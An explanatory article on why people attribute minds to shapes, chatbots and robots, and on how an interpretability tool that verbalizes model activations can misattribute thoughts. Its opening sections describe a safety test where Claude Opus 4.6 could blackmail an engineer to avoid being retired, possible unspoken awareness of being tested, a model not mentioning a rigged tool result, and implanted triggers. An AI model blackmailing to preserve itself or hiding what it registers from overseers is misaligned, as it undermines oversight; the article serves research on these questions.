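# Attributing Thoughts to Machines: Human Overattribution of Mind and the Errors of AI-Built Translation Tools

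## What can go wrong when a thought is attributed to a machine?

Mental-state attribution means saying or judging that something believes, wants, feels, intends or is aware. People do it to one another all day, mostly without noticing, and they also do it to pets, cars, cartoon shapes and computer programs. Overattribution is crediting a thing with a mental state it lacks, and underattribution is overlooking or denying one it has. Psychologists have studied attributions to mindless objects since the 1940s, and chatbots have made the subject practically important. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and released transcripts of his conversations with it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* recounts that few if any experts agreed with him.

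Lemoine's transcripts contained text that LaMDA had written. Since 2024, researchers have also built tools that translate the numbers inside a language model into English sentences. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one such tool, a natural language autoencoder. When its researchers ran the tool on Claude Opus 4.6's response in a safety test, the output included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

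*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the test. In a simulated workplace, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers want to know whether it will blackmail him. In this run it did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. The remark about a constructed scenario appeared only in the tool's output, so it is natural to infer that the model suspected a test but did not say so. That may be correct, but it could also be wrong in three quite different ways, and ruling out one does little to rule out the others.

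### From numbers to thoughts

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token. Each list, called an activation, is the model's internal state at that layer and token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the tool, compares activations to neural activity in the brain and describes them as encoding Claude's thoughts.

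The word "thoughts" assumes a good deal, and "representation" is more cautious. An activation represents something if it carries information about that thing and the model's later processing uses the information. The second condition matters because a system can contain information without using it. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) imagines a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. The sheikh possesses the information in it in a sense, but not in a sense that could explain anything he does.

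Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The researchers used a separate technique to trace how internal components affected the output. They found that a component for "ends in 91" was active before the tool call and outweighed the component for "ends in 92". So the model had represented its own earlier result, and that representation helped determine its answer.

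To believe something is to take it to be true, and philosophers disagree about whether a representation like this one counts as a belief. Consciousness is a separate question. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* describes it as the subjective awareness of oneself and the environment, and the arithmetic example gives no evidence about whether Opus 4.6 has such awareness.

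### Wrong content, wrong source, no thinker

Anthropic's tool writes its sentences with a verbalizer, a second language model that receives an activation from the target model and describes it. A wrong-content error occurs when the target model represents something, but not what the description states. The sentence from the blackmail test contains several claims: someone constructed the scenario, they had a purpose, the purpose was manipulation, and the one being manipulated was "me". Perhaps the activation represented only a resemblance to fiction, and the verbalizer added the rest.

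The proven errors in content concern the input text, because readers can check those claims against the text itself. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. For a couplet about a rabbit, it produced "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Anthropic concedes that the same problem could affect claims about the model's internal reasoning, which are harder to verify.

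Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these inventions confabulations. In the wider sense of the word, a confabulation is a fluent, plausible statement produced without access to what it describes and without intent to deceive. It can still be true. A verbalizer that described every user of a coding assistant as a programmer would usually be right without reading anything from the activation. A verbalizer's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of access to the activation than it seems, though its errors are good evidence of confabulation.

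Some overattribution may come from putting a state into words. Dennett (1981) observes in *True Believers* that language pushes people to state convictions more precisely than they hold them. His comic example is a diner who orders baked beans and whose waiter asks how many. A verbalizer can only output sentences, so it will describe even a vague internal state with a grammatical subject, a verb and often a motive.

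In a wrong-source error, the thought in the description belongs to something other than the target model. The most obvious candidate is the verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target and can draw its own conclusions. Given an activation that carried only "engineer, affair, shutdown", it could infer that the scene was a safety test, and the suspicion would then have originated in the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this kind of inference beyond the activation as the most worrying possibility about their method. The verbalizer's early training adds to the concern because it was based on another model's guesses about what a model thinks. Before training the verbalizer to produce descriptions from which the activation could be recovered, the researchers trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine the internal processing of a hypothetical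 language model reading a text. They tried to limit the harm by using mainly ordinary text instead of chat transcripts at this stage, but they say they did not study the resulting biases carefully.

The human reader can also be the source of the error. In the arithmetic case, the descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore took the references to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. Their reading seems sensible, but someone who expected the model to scheme could easily have taken the same output as evidence of a plan.

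The remaining error is to attribute a thought where there is no thinker, and it can occur even when the translation is perfect. Suppose the target model represents the scenario as constructed and manipulative, and the verbalizer reports exactly that. The model might still not be suspicious, because it might contain this information without having any mental state. The phrase "this feels like" makes this possibility easy to overlook.

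Underattribution has the same structure. A verbalizer can omit something the target represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be impossible to put into words. Their example is a model that cannot name a trigger implanted in it, although other techniques can detect the trigger. A wary reader can dismiss a genuine representation as the verbalizer's invention. Someone who has already decided that no machine thinks will classify every accurate report as a case where there is no thinker.

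### The intentional stance

People can talk about a machine's beliefs without making a mistake, or even a claim about its inner life. Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. Taking the physical stance means working from the system's material state and the laws of nature. Taking the design stance means assuming that the system will work as its makers intended, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as having beliefs and desires.

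Dennett describes how to predict a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This is often the only method a human can use against a chess computer. The player might predict that the machine will leave a knight alone because it "knows" that taking the knight would mean losing a rook.

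The method can be applied far too widely. Dennett's own counterexample is the lectern he was speaking from. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but the prediction is worthless because everybody already knew that, and the beliefs and desires added no predictive power. Thermostats are an intermediate case. One can say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but the same mechanism, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Even if one grants the thermostat something like a belief, "the room is too cold" is more specific than the mechanism justifies, so this is a small case of attributing the wrong content.

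The stance's implications for the no-thinker error changed as Dennett's view changed. In 1971 he claimed only that ascribing beliefs to a system helps to explain and predict what it does, not that the system really has beliefs, and he set consciousness aside. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. On the later view, Opus 4.6 suspected a test if the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour includes that suspicion. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds a requirement he calls unity. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and a physiological account might reveal nothing that those behaviours share and other behaviours lack. In that case, "it wants food" captures a pattern that the physiological account misses. A mental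 explanation has much less to unify in a thermostat that closes one switch. A system could meet both Dennett's later standard and Bennett's whether or not it felt anything.

### What "too ready to see minds" means

The complaint that people see minds too readily combines two separate failings, which signal detection theory distinguishes. For example, an observer might watch 200 clips of a moving dot, 100 steered by a person and 100 by a random program, and say whether there is a mind behind each dot. Answering "yes" is a hit when a person steers the dot and a false alarm, or overattribution, when the program does. Answering "no" is a miss, or underattribution, when a person steers the dot and a correct rejection when the program does.

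Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the observer tells the two kinds of clip apart. Bias, written c, measures how far the observer leans towards one answer whatever the clip shows. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. A negative c is a lean towards "yes". Four invented observers show how the two measures come apart:

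| Observer | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 95 | 36 | 2.0 | −0.64 |
| C | 64 | 36 | 0.7 | 0 |
| D | 64 | 5 | 2.0 | +0.64 |

B and C each see a mind in 36 mindless clips, but only B is too ready to see minds. C has no leaning either way but is bad at telling the clips apart. If B tried to be stricter, B would probably perform like D, who makes only 5 false alarms but overlooks 36 real people and is no better than B at telling the clips apart.

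A bias is not always a defect. *Religion and Morality*, a review of the psychology of both, sets out the argument that for early humans, mistaking a predator for a rustling tree was more harmful than mistaking a rustling tree for a predator, so a bias towards seeing predators could be beneficial overall.

Response bias and sensitivity can move together in real samples. Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, tested 723 people on detecting patterns in noise, and those with stronger paranormal beliefs had both a more liberal bias and lower sensitivity. It is less clear what the bias is towards. *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs* reports an experiment at a paranormal fair in which visitors classified ambiguous images as faces or houses. Believers showed no bias towards faces. Earlier studies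 had found that believers over-detect agents, but those studies offered no non-agent alternative such as houses, so a general habit of answering "yes" would have produced the same result.

### Measuring the error without knowing the truth

Nobody can sort chatbot cases into "mind" and "no mind" beforehand or, therefore, count hits and false alarms directly. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* separates the question of whether a system is sentient from the question of how people experience it. Researchers can make progress on the second while the first stays open, and they have two main ways of catching errors.

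One approach is to use things that everybody agrees have no mind. The psychologists Heider and Simmel used an animation of moving shapes, and *The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* cites their work as evidence of a strong human tendency to attribute intentional agency. If viewers mean what they say about the shapes, every such attribution is a false alarm. But this fills in only one column of the table. With no minds present there are no hits or misses, so an experimenter cannot tell an observer like B from one like C.

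The alternative is to keep the thing being judged the same and change something that has no bearing on whether it has a mind. Szymanek and colleagues showed 74 people displays of moving dots. Half of the displays contained a human walker made of 12 points, half contained the same points scrambled, and all had extra dots as visual noise. The researchers told one group that 75% of the displays held a walker and the other group that 25% did. The first group was more inclined to report a walker. The gap in bias between the groups was about 1.55 standard deviations at the highest level of noise and about half that at the lowest. It vanished among the 26 participants who guessed the purpose of the study before the halfway point. Trusting the stated odds was reasonable, since odds are evidence, but these odds were false and changed people's answers even though the displays stayed the same.

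A shift like this proves that some judgements are wrong, but not which ones. If people credit a chatbot with feelings 60% of the time under one condition and 40% under another, while the chatbot itself stays the same, the higher figure might reflect overattribution or the lower one underattribution. Szymanek and colleagues could say more only because they knew where the walkers were. Calling a factor irrelevant also requires an argument. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites findings that phrases such as "I might be wrong" make a language model seem more conscious to people. Such a phrase looks irrelevant if a developer can add it with one line of instructions, but it may be relevant to some mental states if it reflects the model's actual uncertainty.

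The same reasoning applies in reverse to verbalizers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect whether the model suspects it is being tested, then checked whether the descriptions changed to match.

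## Why do people see minds in shapes and simple programs?

The best-known evidence that people see minds in mindless things is a film of moving cardboard shapes. To make it, Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, photographed a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc on a glass plate, shifting them slightly between exposures. In the film, which lasts about two and a half minutes, the shapes move in and around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. The large triangle hits the small triangle until the small one stops moving against a wall, and meanwhile the disc goes into the rectangle. Later the small triangle and the disc leave the screen together, and the large triangle strikes the sides of the rectangle until they break.

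Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chase" in their own summary of the film's scenes because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. They showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women.

| Viewers | Film | Instructions | Saw living beings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | Forwards | Write down what happened | 33 |
| 36 | Forwards | Treat the movements as actions of persons, then answer ten questions | 36 |
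| 44 | Backwards | Answer four of the same questions | 42 |

Only the first row shows what people do unprompted. The third group had to answer "What kind of a person is the big triangle?", which assumes that the triangle is a person. In the first group, one woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. Two others took the shapes for birds, and most of the rest took them for people. Nineteen wrote a connected story, typically about a man who has arranged to meet a girl and finds that she has brought another man.

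The second group knew they were supposed to see persons but had not been told what kind, and they still gave similar descriptions. Thirty-five of the 36 called the large triangle aggressive or something close to it, 33 wrote that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection, and half took the film to be about two men fighting over a woman. Viewers of the backwards film told much more varied stories, including one about a man at the mercy of Fate, another about a prisoner and his executioner, and a third about parents quarrelling over a child. The shapes were the same, so the thoughts people attribute must depend in large part on the order and direction of the movements.

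The viewers may not have been wrong. Heider and Simmel had moved the shapes by hand through what they called a fight, so viewers who saw a fight recognized something the film-makers had put there, as readers of a novel do. If the viewers made an error, it was attributing anger to the cardboard. Heider and Simmel studied how people's responses depend on what is on the screen, and set aside whether those responses are correct.

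### Chasing and being faced

Many researchers were still using the original video some 75 years later, according to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, but a single film cannot show which movements lead people to see minds in shapes. In *The Psychophysics of Chasing* (2009), Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl studied only the perception that one shape is chasing another, and varied the evidence for it by degrees.

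Their displays contained several moving discs. On some trials one disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep", and viewers had to find the chase. The simplest wolf, called "heat-seeking", always heads straight for the sheep. The researchers then allowed the wolf to stray from the direct line by up to a set angle, which they called chasing subtlety. At a subtlety of 30 degrees, each step points within 30 degrees of the sheep on either side, so the wolf wanders a little but still closes in.

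The discs have no desires, but the program determines whether one disc's movement depends on another's position. The experimenter can therefore count misses as well as false alarms, which Heider and Simmel could not do. Viewers readily saw direct pursuit but often failed to notice pursuit when the wolf approached more indirectly. Gao and his colleagues compared this indirect approach to stalking.

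They also found that it matters whether the shapes face each other. Gao and Scholl, working with Gregory McCarthy, then built a display in which facing was the only cue (Bownds, 2010, *Wolfpack effect*, reproducing their summary). Dart-shaped figures moved at random but kept pointing at a moving disc. In a matched control display, the darts moved just as randomly but stayed at right angles to the disc. The darts that pointed at the disc seemed to be hunting it together. This impression made people worse at detecting a real chase elsewhere in the display, and when they steered the disc themselves, they avoided those darts.

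This is a clearer case of overattribution than the 1944 film, since nobody had scripted a hunt and the darts moved independently of the disc. The behavioural effects also matter because a participant who merely wants to please the experimenter can write a story about a jealous triangle, but has no reason to do badly at the task.

*Testing model predictions for a chase detection task* acknowledges that how people detect a chase remains poorly understood. The evidence is also narrow. Chasing has probably been studied more than any other intention, but *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* (2023) observes that researchers have often relied on one simple, heat-seeking algorithm. A visual system that picks out pursuit from a few cues might contribute to the impression that a triangle is chasing a disc, but much more would be needed to explain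 why the triangle seems jealous.

### ELIZA

Words can produce the same effect without movement. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a conversation program called ELIZA between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's statements into questions. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) printed a sample conversation and explained the program, hoping to dispel its magic.

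In that conversation the user types "You are afraid of me." The program checks each word against a list of keywords and finds "you". As it scans, it replaces "you" with "I" and "me" with "you", which gives "I are afraid of you". The program then tries the keyword's patterns in order. The first, (0 I REMIND YOU OF 0), where 0 stands for any number of words, does not fit. The next, (0 I ARE 0), fits and splits the sentence into four parts: nothing, "I", "are", and "afraid of you". One of this pattern's reply templates is DOES IT PLEASE YOU TO BELIEVE I AM 4. The program replaces the 4 with the fourth part and prints "Does it please you to believe I am afraid of you".

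The previous template on the list is WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4. ELIZA had used it a few lines earlier, when the user called it "not very aggressive", and it uses the templates in turn to avoid repetition. It would have followed the same procedure if the user had typed a nonsensical statement such as "You are made of cheese".

ELIZA produces the cleverest-looking line in the conversation when it finds no keyword in the user's one-word message, "Bullies". Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program saves a reworded copy to use when a later message has no keyword. It had saved one from "my boyfriend made me come here", and it responds to "Bullies" by asking whether that has anything to do with the fact that the user's boyfriend made them come. To a reader, this looks like a therapist connecting the bullies with the boyfriend. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*,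 Weizenbaum (1967) told his readers that, apart from this line, any continuity they had noticed in the conversation was "entirely illusionary", because each reply depended only on the sentence before it.

The "ELIZA effect", a name coined later, is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its output reads as if it understood. The original evidence for the effect is thin. In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum mentioned that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many. Their mistake was also unusual, because they thought a person was typing, and if that were true, it would be reasonable to assume that the typist understood.

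Weizenbaum's secretary is the more interesting case because she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that she was talking to a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as evidence that the program created an illusion of understanding. It might be, but she may simply not have wanted him to read what she typed, just as people want privacy when they write in a diary.

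DOCTOR's users were also told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to step out of the role. These instructions resemble what Heider and Simmel told their second group. How a user treated the program is therefore weak evidence of what that user believed. The program's replies also quickly got worse when a user did step out of the role.

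Weizenbaum gave a good account of how the illusion keeps itself going, though he offered no measurements. A psychiatrist who hears about a boat trip and replies "Tell me about boats" does not seem ignorant of boats, because the patient assumes the question has a purpose. The patient supplies the knowledge and insight, then credits the psychiatrist with them. An odd reply can even improve the patient's opinion of the psychiatrist, since it invites a more elaborate explanation of what the psychiatrist must have meant. Weizenbaum thought that if these explanations become too strained or contradict one another, the user may conclude that the partner was not so clever after all.

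### An over-sensitive detector of agents

Weizenbaum's account depends on the conventions of conversation, so it cannot explain the darts. In *Faces in the Clouds* (1993), the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie offered a more general explanation. He argued that seeing agents in an uncertain world is a good bet, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a miss. The psychologist Justin Barrett built on this idea by proposing a specific mental mechanism, a "hyperactive agency detection device" that responds to very slight evidence of an agent. Both men wanted to explain belief in gods and spirits, and they used moving triangles as supporting evidence.

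The reasoning about costs is simple to write down. Let running away cost r, and let failing to run from a real predator cost d. If the probability of a predator is p, staying put costs p × d on average, so it is better to run whenever

p > r / d

If being caught is a hundred times as bad as running, it is better to run whenever the chance of being caught exceeds 1%. Near that threshold, about 99 in 100 runs are false alarms, but running is still the right policy. In signal detection theory, this is a strongly negative bias (c) with no loss of sensitivity.

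But this argument is about when to run, while the hypothesis is about what people perceive or believe. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson emphasise this distinction in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010). A hiker can run at a 2% chance of a bear while correctly believing that there is almost certainly no bear. If missing a bear is much worse than running from nothing, that explains the jumpy behaviour without any false belief in agents. Explaining the false belief requires a further claim, that evolution could not produce the caution without it or could do so more easily with it, and this claim needs its own evidence.

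If the detector exists to protect people from predators, it should become more sensitive when they feel threatened. David Maij, Hein van Schie and Michiel van Elk tested this in *The Boundary Conditions of the Hypersensitive Agency Detection Device*. They made participants feel threatened and then asked them to detect agents, for example by finding a human figure in moving dots. Threat had little or no effect. Laboratory threats are mild because participants know they are safe, so this result does not refute the idea. Still, the idea lacks evidence that should have been among the easiest to find.

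The chasing experiments only partly fit Guthrie and Barrett's account. People avoid the darts that face them, as Guthrie and Barrett would expect, but they fail to notice subtle pursuit. Many predators stalk, so a detector whose purpose was to avoid missing predators should be especially good at noticing an indirect approach.

Some apparent evidence for a dedicated detector may also reflect more general habits of judgement, such as paranormal believers' readiness to answer "yes" or the trust that participants in Szymanek and colleagues' study put in the stated odds. Such habits would affect people's answers in the same way whether they were looking for a walker, a word or a tumour on a scan.

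Even a detector that worked exactly as Barrett describes would only partly explain most of this section's examples. It might lead a viewer to see the large triangle as an agent, but it would not explain why she sees him as blinded by rage at losing a girl. It helps even less with ELIZA, because the secretary already knew she was using a program and had no ambiguous cue, such as a rustle in the bushes, to interpret.

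### Knowledge, prediction and company

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo set out a different theory in *On Seeing Human* (2007) to explain when people anthropomorphise and when they do not. In their view, people reason about an unfamiliar thing by starting from what they know best, human beings, and correct for the differences only if they have the knowledge and inclination to do so. The need to understand and predict one's surroundings (effectance motivation) and the need for company (sociality motivation) both make anthropomorphism more likely. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo also apply the theory to dehumanisation in *Social Cognition Unbound* (2010), so they mean it to cover underattribution as well as overattribution.

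The theory holds that people start from what they know about humans, which fits the content of their attributions well. Nearly all of Heider and Simmel's viewers saw people with recognisably human troubles, though they could have seen three insects or three magnets. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley describes this knowledge as the only lens that people have, and adds that eyes or a voice on an object can bring the idea of a human to mind. The claim that people draw on what they know about humans is hard to test in isolation, though, because almost any attribution of a human thought is consistent with it.

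Experiments can test more precisely whether the need to predict leads people to see minds. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) began with a survey in which people whose computers gave them more trouble were also more inclined to say that the machine seemed to have a mind of its own. That correlation could arise because people who like to complain say both things, so the researchers then gave participants descriptions of gadgets and varied how predictable each one sounded. Participants gave the unpredictable versions higher ratings for having minds. When other participants judged such gadgets in a brain scanner, the unpredictable ones produced more activity in regions that people also use to think about other people's minds. Chicago Booth quotes Epley's conclusion that perceiving a mind in an object "may not be mere metaphor". The scans are some evidence,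 though indirect, that people were not only using a figure of speech, because the same regions could also be active when someone entertains a metaphor about a person.

A more serious problem with the gadget experiment is that an alarm clock that acts unpredictably also seems to act by itself, which is a sign of agency. Participants may have inferred agency from the description, without feeling any need for control. A further experiment addressed this by keeping the object the same and varying the motive. Participants who stood to gain from predicting its behaviour anthropomorphised it more than those who did not. In a final study, Waytz and colleagues told some people to anthropomorphise what they saw, and this made it seem more predictable and understandable to them. That does not show that their predictions were any better, which on Dennett's view is what decides whether the attribution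 was worth making.

The chasing results show that unpredictability can't be the whole explanation. A heat-seeking wolf is the most predictable wolf, yet people most readily see it as chasing. A disc that wanders completely at random is as unpredictable as anything on the screen, but nobody would think it was pursuing something. People seem to see minds in things whose behavior is hard to explain in simple mechanical terms but makes sense as the pursuit of a goal.

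*Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) cites several studies in which a need for control or predictability led people to see more mind in God or in other people. These studies extend the idea but do not repeat the gadget experiments. They are also not fully independent support, because two of the cited works share authors with *Making Sense by Making Sentient*.

Epley, Scott Akalis, Waytz and Cacioppo tested whether a need for company leads people to see minds in nonhuman things in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (2008). In their first study, about 20 people read about gadgets such as Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away so that its owner has to get up and catch it. They rated how far each gadget had traits such as a mind of its own, intentions and emotions. Lonelier people gave higher ratings, with a correlation of about 0.5. With so few participants,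 the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1, which is very weak, to about 0.8, which is very strong.

The other two studies tried to make people feel lonely. In one, participants received fake results from a personality test. Those told they would probably end up alone reported stronger belief in supernatural agents such as God and ghosts than those told they would have lasting relationships. In the other, participants watched a film clip about isolation, a frightening clip or a neutral one and then chose words to describe a pet. Those who saw the clip about isolation more often described the pet as thoughtful or sympathetic. The frightening clip did not have this effect, so bad feelings in general were not responsible.

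The gadget study is the only one of the three that clearly bears on overattribution, and it is the smallest. The other two experiments didn't use things that plainly have no mind. Believing in God is not the same as misjudging an object. Dogs do have feelings, so a lonely owner who credits a dog with more of them might be correcting an earlier underestimate.

Jennifer Bartz, Kristina Tchalova and Can Fenerci repeated the gadget study with 178 people in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (2016) and again found that lonelier people anthropomorphised more. They also found that people who had just thought about a close, supportive relationship anthropomorphised less, which supports the idea that the need for company helps cause anthropomorphism. But attachment anxiety, a persistent worry about being abandoned, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did.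 If that is right, the important factor is how strongly someone seeks closeness, and many people who are alone do not seek it.

Motives of this kind can explain why one person anthropomorphises more than another, or more on a bad day, but not why almost everyone does it. In Heider and Simmel's first group, 33 of the 34 women saw living beings in the film, and it is unlikely that all 33 were lonely.

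## How is mind attribution measured, and do people mean it literally?

Psychologists measure mind attribution mainly by asking people which mental states a thing has and by watching how they behave towards it. Neither method settles what people believe, because someone can call a car stubborn or thank a computer without thinking it has a mind. A high score is therefore evidence of overattribution only if people mean their answers literally and the thing lacks the mental states they attribute to it.

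### Two dimensions of mind, or three

Researchers used to assume that people see things as simply having more or less mind. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested this with 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters, including a frog, a dog, a five-year-old girl, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, and the respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on it.

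In the hunger survey, for example, a respondent sees pictures of Kismet and the frog side by side and judges which is "more capable of feeling hungry". The five answers range from "much more this one" under one picture, through "both equally", to "much more this one" under the other. Suppose "much more" is worth two points, "slightly more" one and "both equally" none. Choosing "much more" for the frog then gives the frog +2 and Kismet −2. Kismet appears in 12 of the 78 comparisons, and its hunger score is the average of its points across all respondents' answers to those 12.

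The researchers collected scores for 18 capacities and looked for capacities that ranked the characters in similar ways. They found two groups, which they called experience and agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and agency included self-control, morality, memory and planning. Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience. They rated Kismet very low on experience and about the middle on agency.

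The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgements. The more agency a character had, the more people thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience), while the more experience it had, the more painful they would find it to harm (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). If the pattern holds for machines, someone who overestimates a robot's agency may blame it for accidents that are its makers' fault, and someone who overestimates its experience may make sacrifices to protect it.

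The evidence for two dimensions is weaker than its influence suggests. Before the researchers adjusted the dimensions to make them easier to interpret, the first accounted for 88% of the variation and the second for only 8%, so most of the differences between characters fit a single scale from less mind to more. The analysis also covered only 13 characters, so a few unusual ones, such as God, may have shaped the result. *Unidimensional Mind Perception* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, describes a later measure by Tzelios and colleagues, who argue that one dimension is enough.

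A more basic problem for measuring overattribution is that the comparison format records only how characters rank against each other. A respondent who thinks neither Kismet nor the frog can feel pain answers "both equally", and so does one who thinks both feel it intensely. Kismet's middling agency means only that people ranked it above some characters and below others. They could have done so without believing it had any agency, since the list also included a fetus and a dead woman. Kismet's description may also have raised its rank. Gray and colleagues told respondents that the robot "perceives" social signals and delivers "his own signals" in return, while they introduced the frog mainly by its size, colour and habitat.

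Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, turned the design around. Instead of comparing many characters on one capacity, most of their participants rated one thing on 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). In the first study, 405 people rated either a beetle or a robot. In the fourth, 431 people rated one of 21 things, ranging from a stapler to a human adult. The capacities fell into three groups each time:

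| Group | Typical capacities |
| --- | --- |
| Body | Getting hungry, feeling pain, feeling tired |
| Heart | Feeling embarrassed, proud or guilty; telling right from wrong |
| Mind | Remembering, seeing, detecting sounds, making choices |

When Weisman and her colleagues used the same 40 capacities in the older comparison format, they again got two dimensions much like experience and agency, so the longer list of capacities was not the reason for the new result. They suggest that people use one scheme to compare beings and another to think about how mental capacities fit together. A count of the dimensions of mind perception therefore means little unless it specifies the task people were doing.

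The 0-to-6 scale is better suited to detecting overattribution because participants can deny a capacity outright. Participants gave the robot fairly high ratings for seeing things and sensing temperatures, and low ones for free will and telling right from wrong. But a robot with a camera and a thermometer does see and detect temperature in an ordinary, functional sense. A high rating for seeing could therefore be a mistake only if the participant meant that the robot has visual experiences.

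Low ratings are ambiguous too. Ratings of "holding beliefs" correlated with ratings of guilt and pride, but hardly at all with ratings of memory and perception. Weisman and colleagues suspect that participants took "beliefs" to mean moral or personal convictions. If so, someone who gave the robot 0 for beliefs might still accept that it can take a door to be open, which is enough for many philosophers to call it a belief. A researcher who overlooked this could wrongly report that the participant denied the robot had beliefs in this broader sense.

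### Mountains with free will and a curious robot

Other questionnaires measure how inclined a person is to anthropomorphise in general. The best known is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley introduced in *Who Sees Human?* (2010). Its 15 questions include "To what extent does the average mountain have free will?" and "To what extent do cows have intentions?" (HRI Scale Database, *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)*, 2025). Scores predict how much moral concern a person shows for an agent and how much responsibility and trust they place in it.

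Five of the questions are about animals, and a person who says that cows have intentions and cheetahs have emotions is probably right, so a high total does not necessarily mean a high rate of error. The other ten questions, about things such as cars, the wind and the ocean, come closer to measuring overattribution, but they may still miss much everyday anthropomorphism. Someone who swears at her printer every morning can truthfully answer that machines have no intentions, because she gives a considered opinion when she answers and can swear without forming one.

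The InStance test measures how people explain particular actions. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. Each story came with two explanations, one mechanical (such as calibration or malfunction) and one mental (such as curiosity or desire). Participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible. The slider started at 50 and ran from 0 (mechanical) to 100 (mental), and a person's score is the average over all the stories.

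The average score was 40.73, slightly on the mechanical side. Marchesi and her colleagues emphasise that this is significantly above 0, but that shows very little, since participants could have scored above 0 without moving any of the sliders. The scores for individual stories, which ranged from about 10 to about 78, are better evidence that people sometimes preferred mental explanations. People also tended to move the slider well to one side rather than leave it near the middle.

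Each story had its own pair of explanations, however, so a high score might mean only that the mechanical one was poor. Before the study, 14 people with philosophy degrees rated the sentences from 0 (totally mechanical) to 10 (totally mental). The mental sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, near the midpoint, so the researchers rewrote 15 pairs. Participants also could not reject both explanations, so someone who thought the robot was simply following a program had to choose the less bad one.

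Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the stories to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that worked best together. Stories in which iCub interacted with a human averaged about 51, and those in which it was alone about 31. Interacting with a human may have made the robot seem more like an agent, but the explanations offered also differed.

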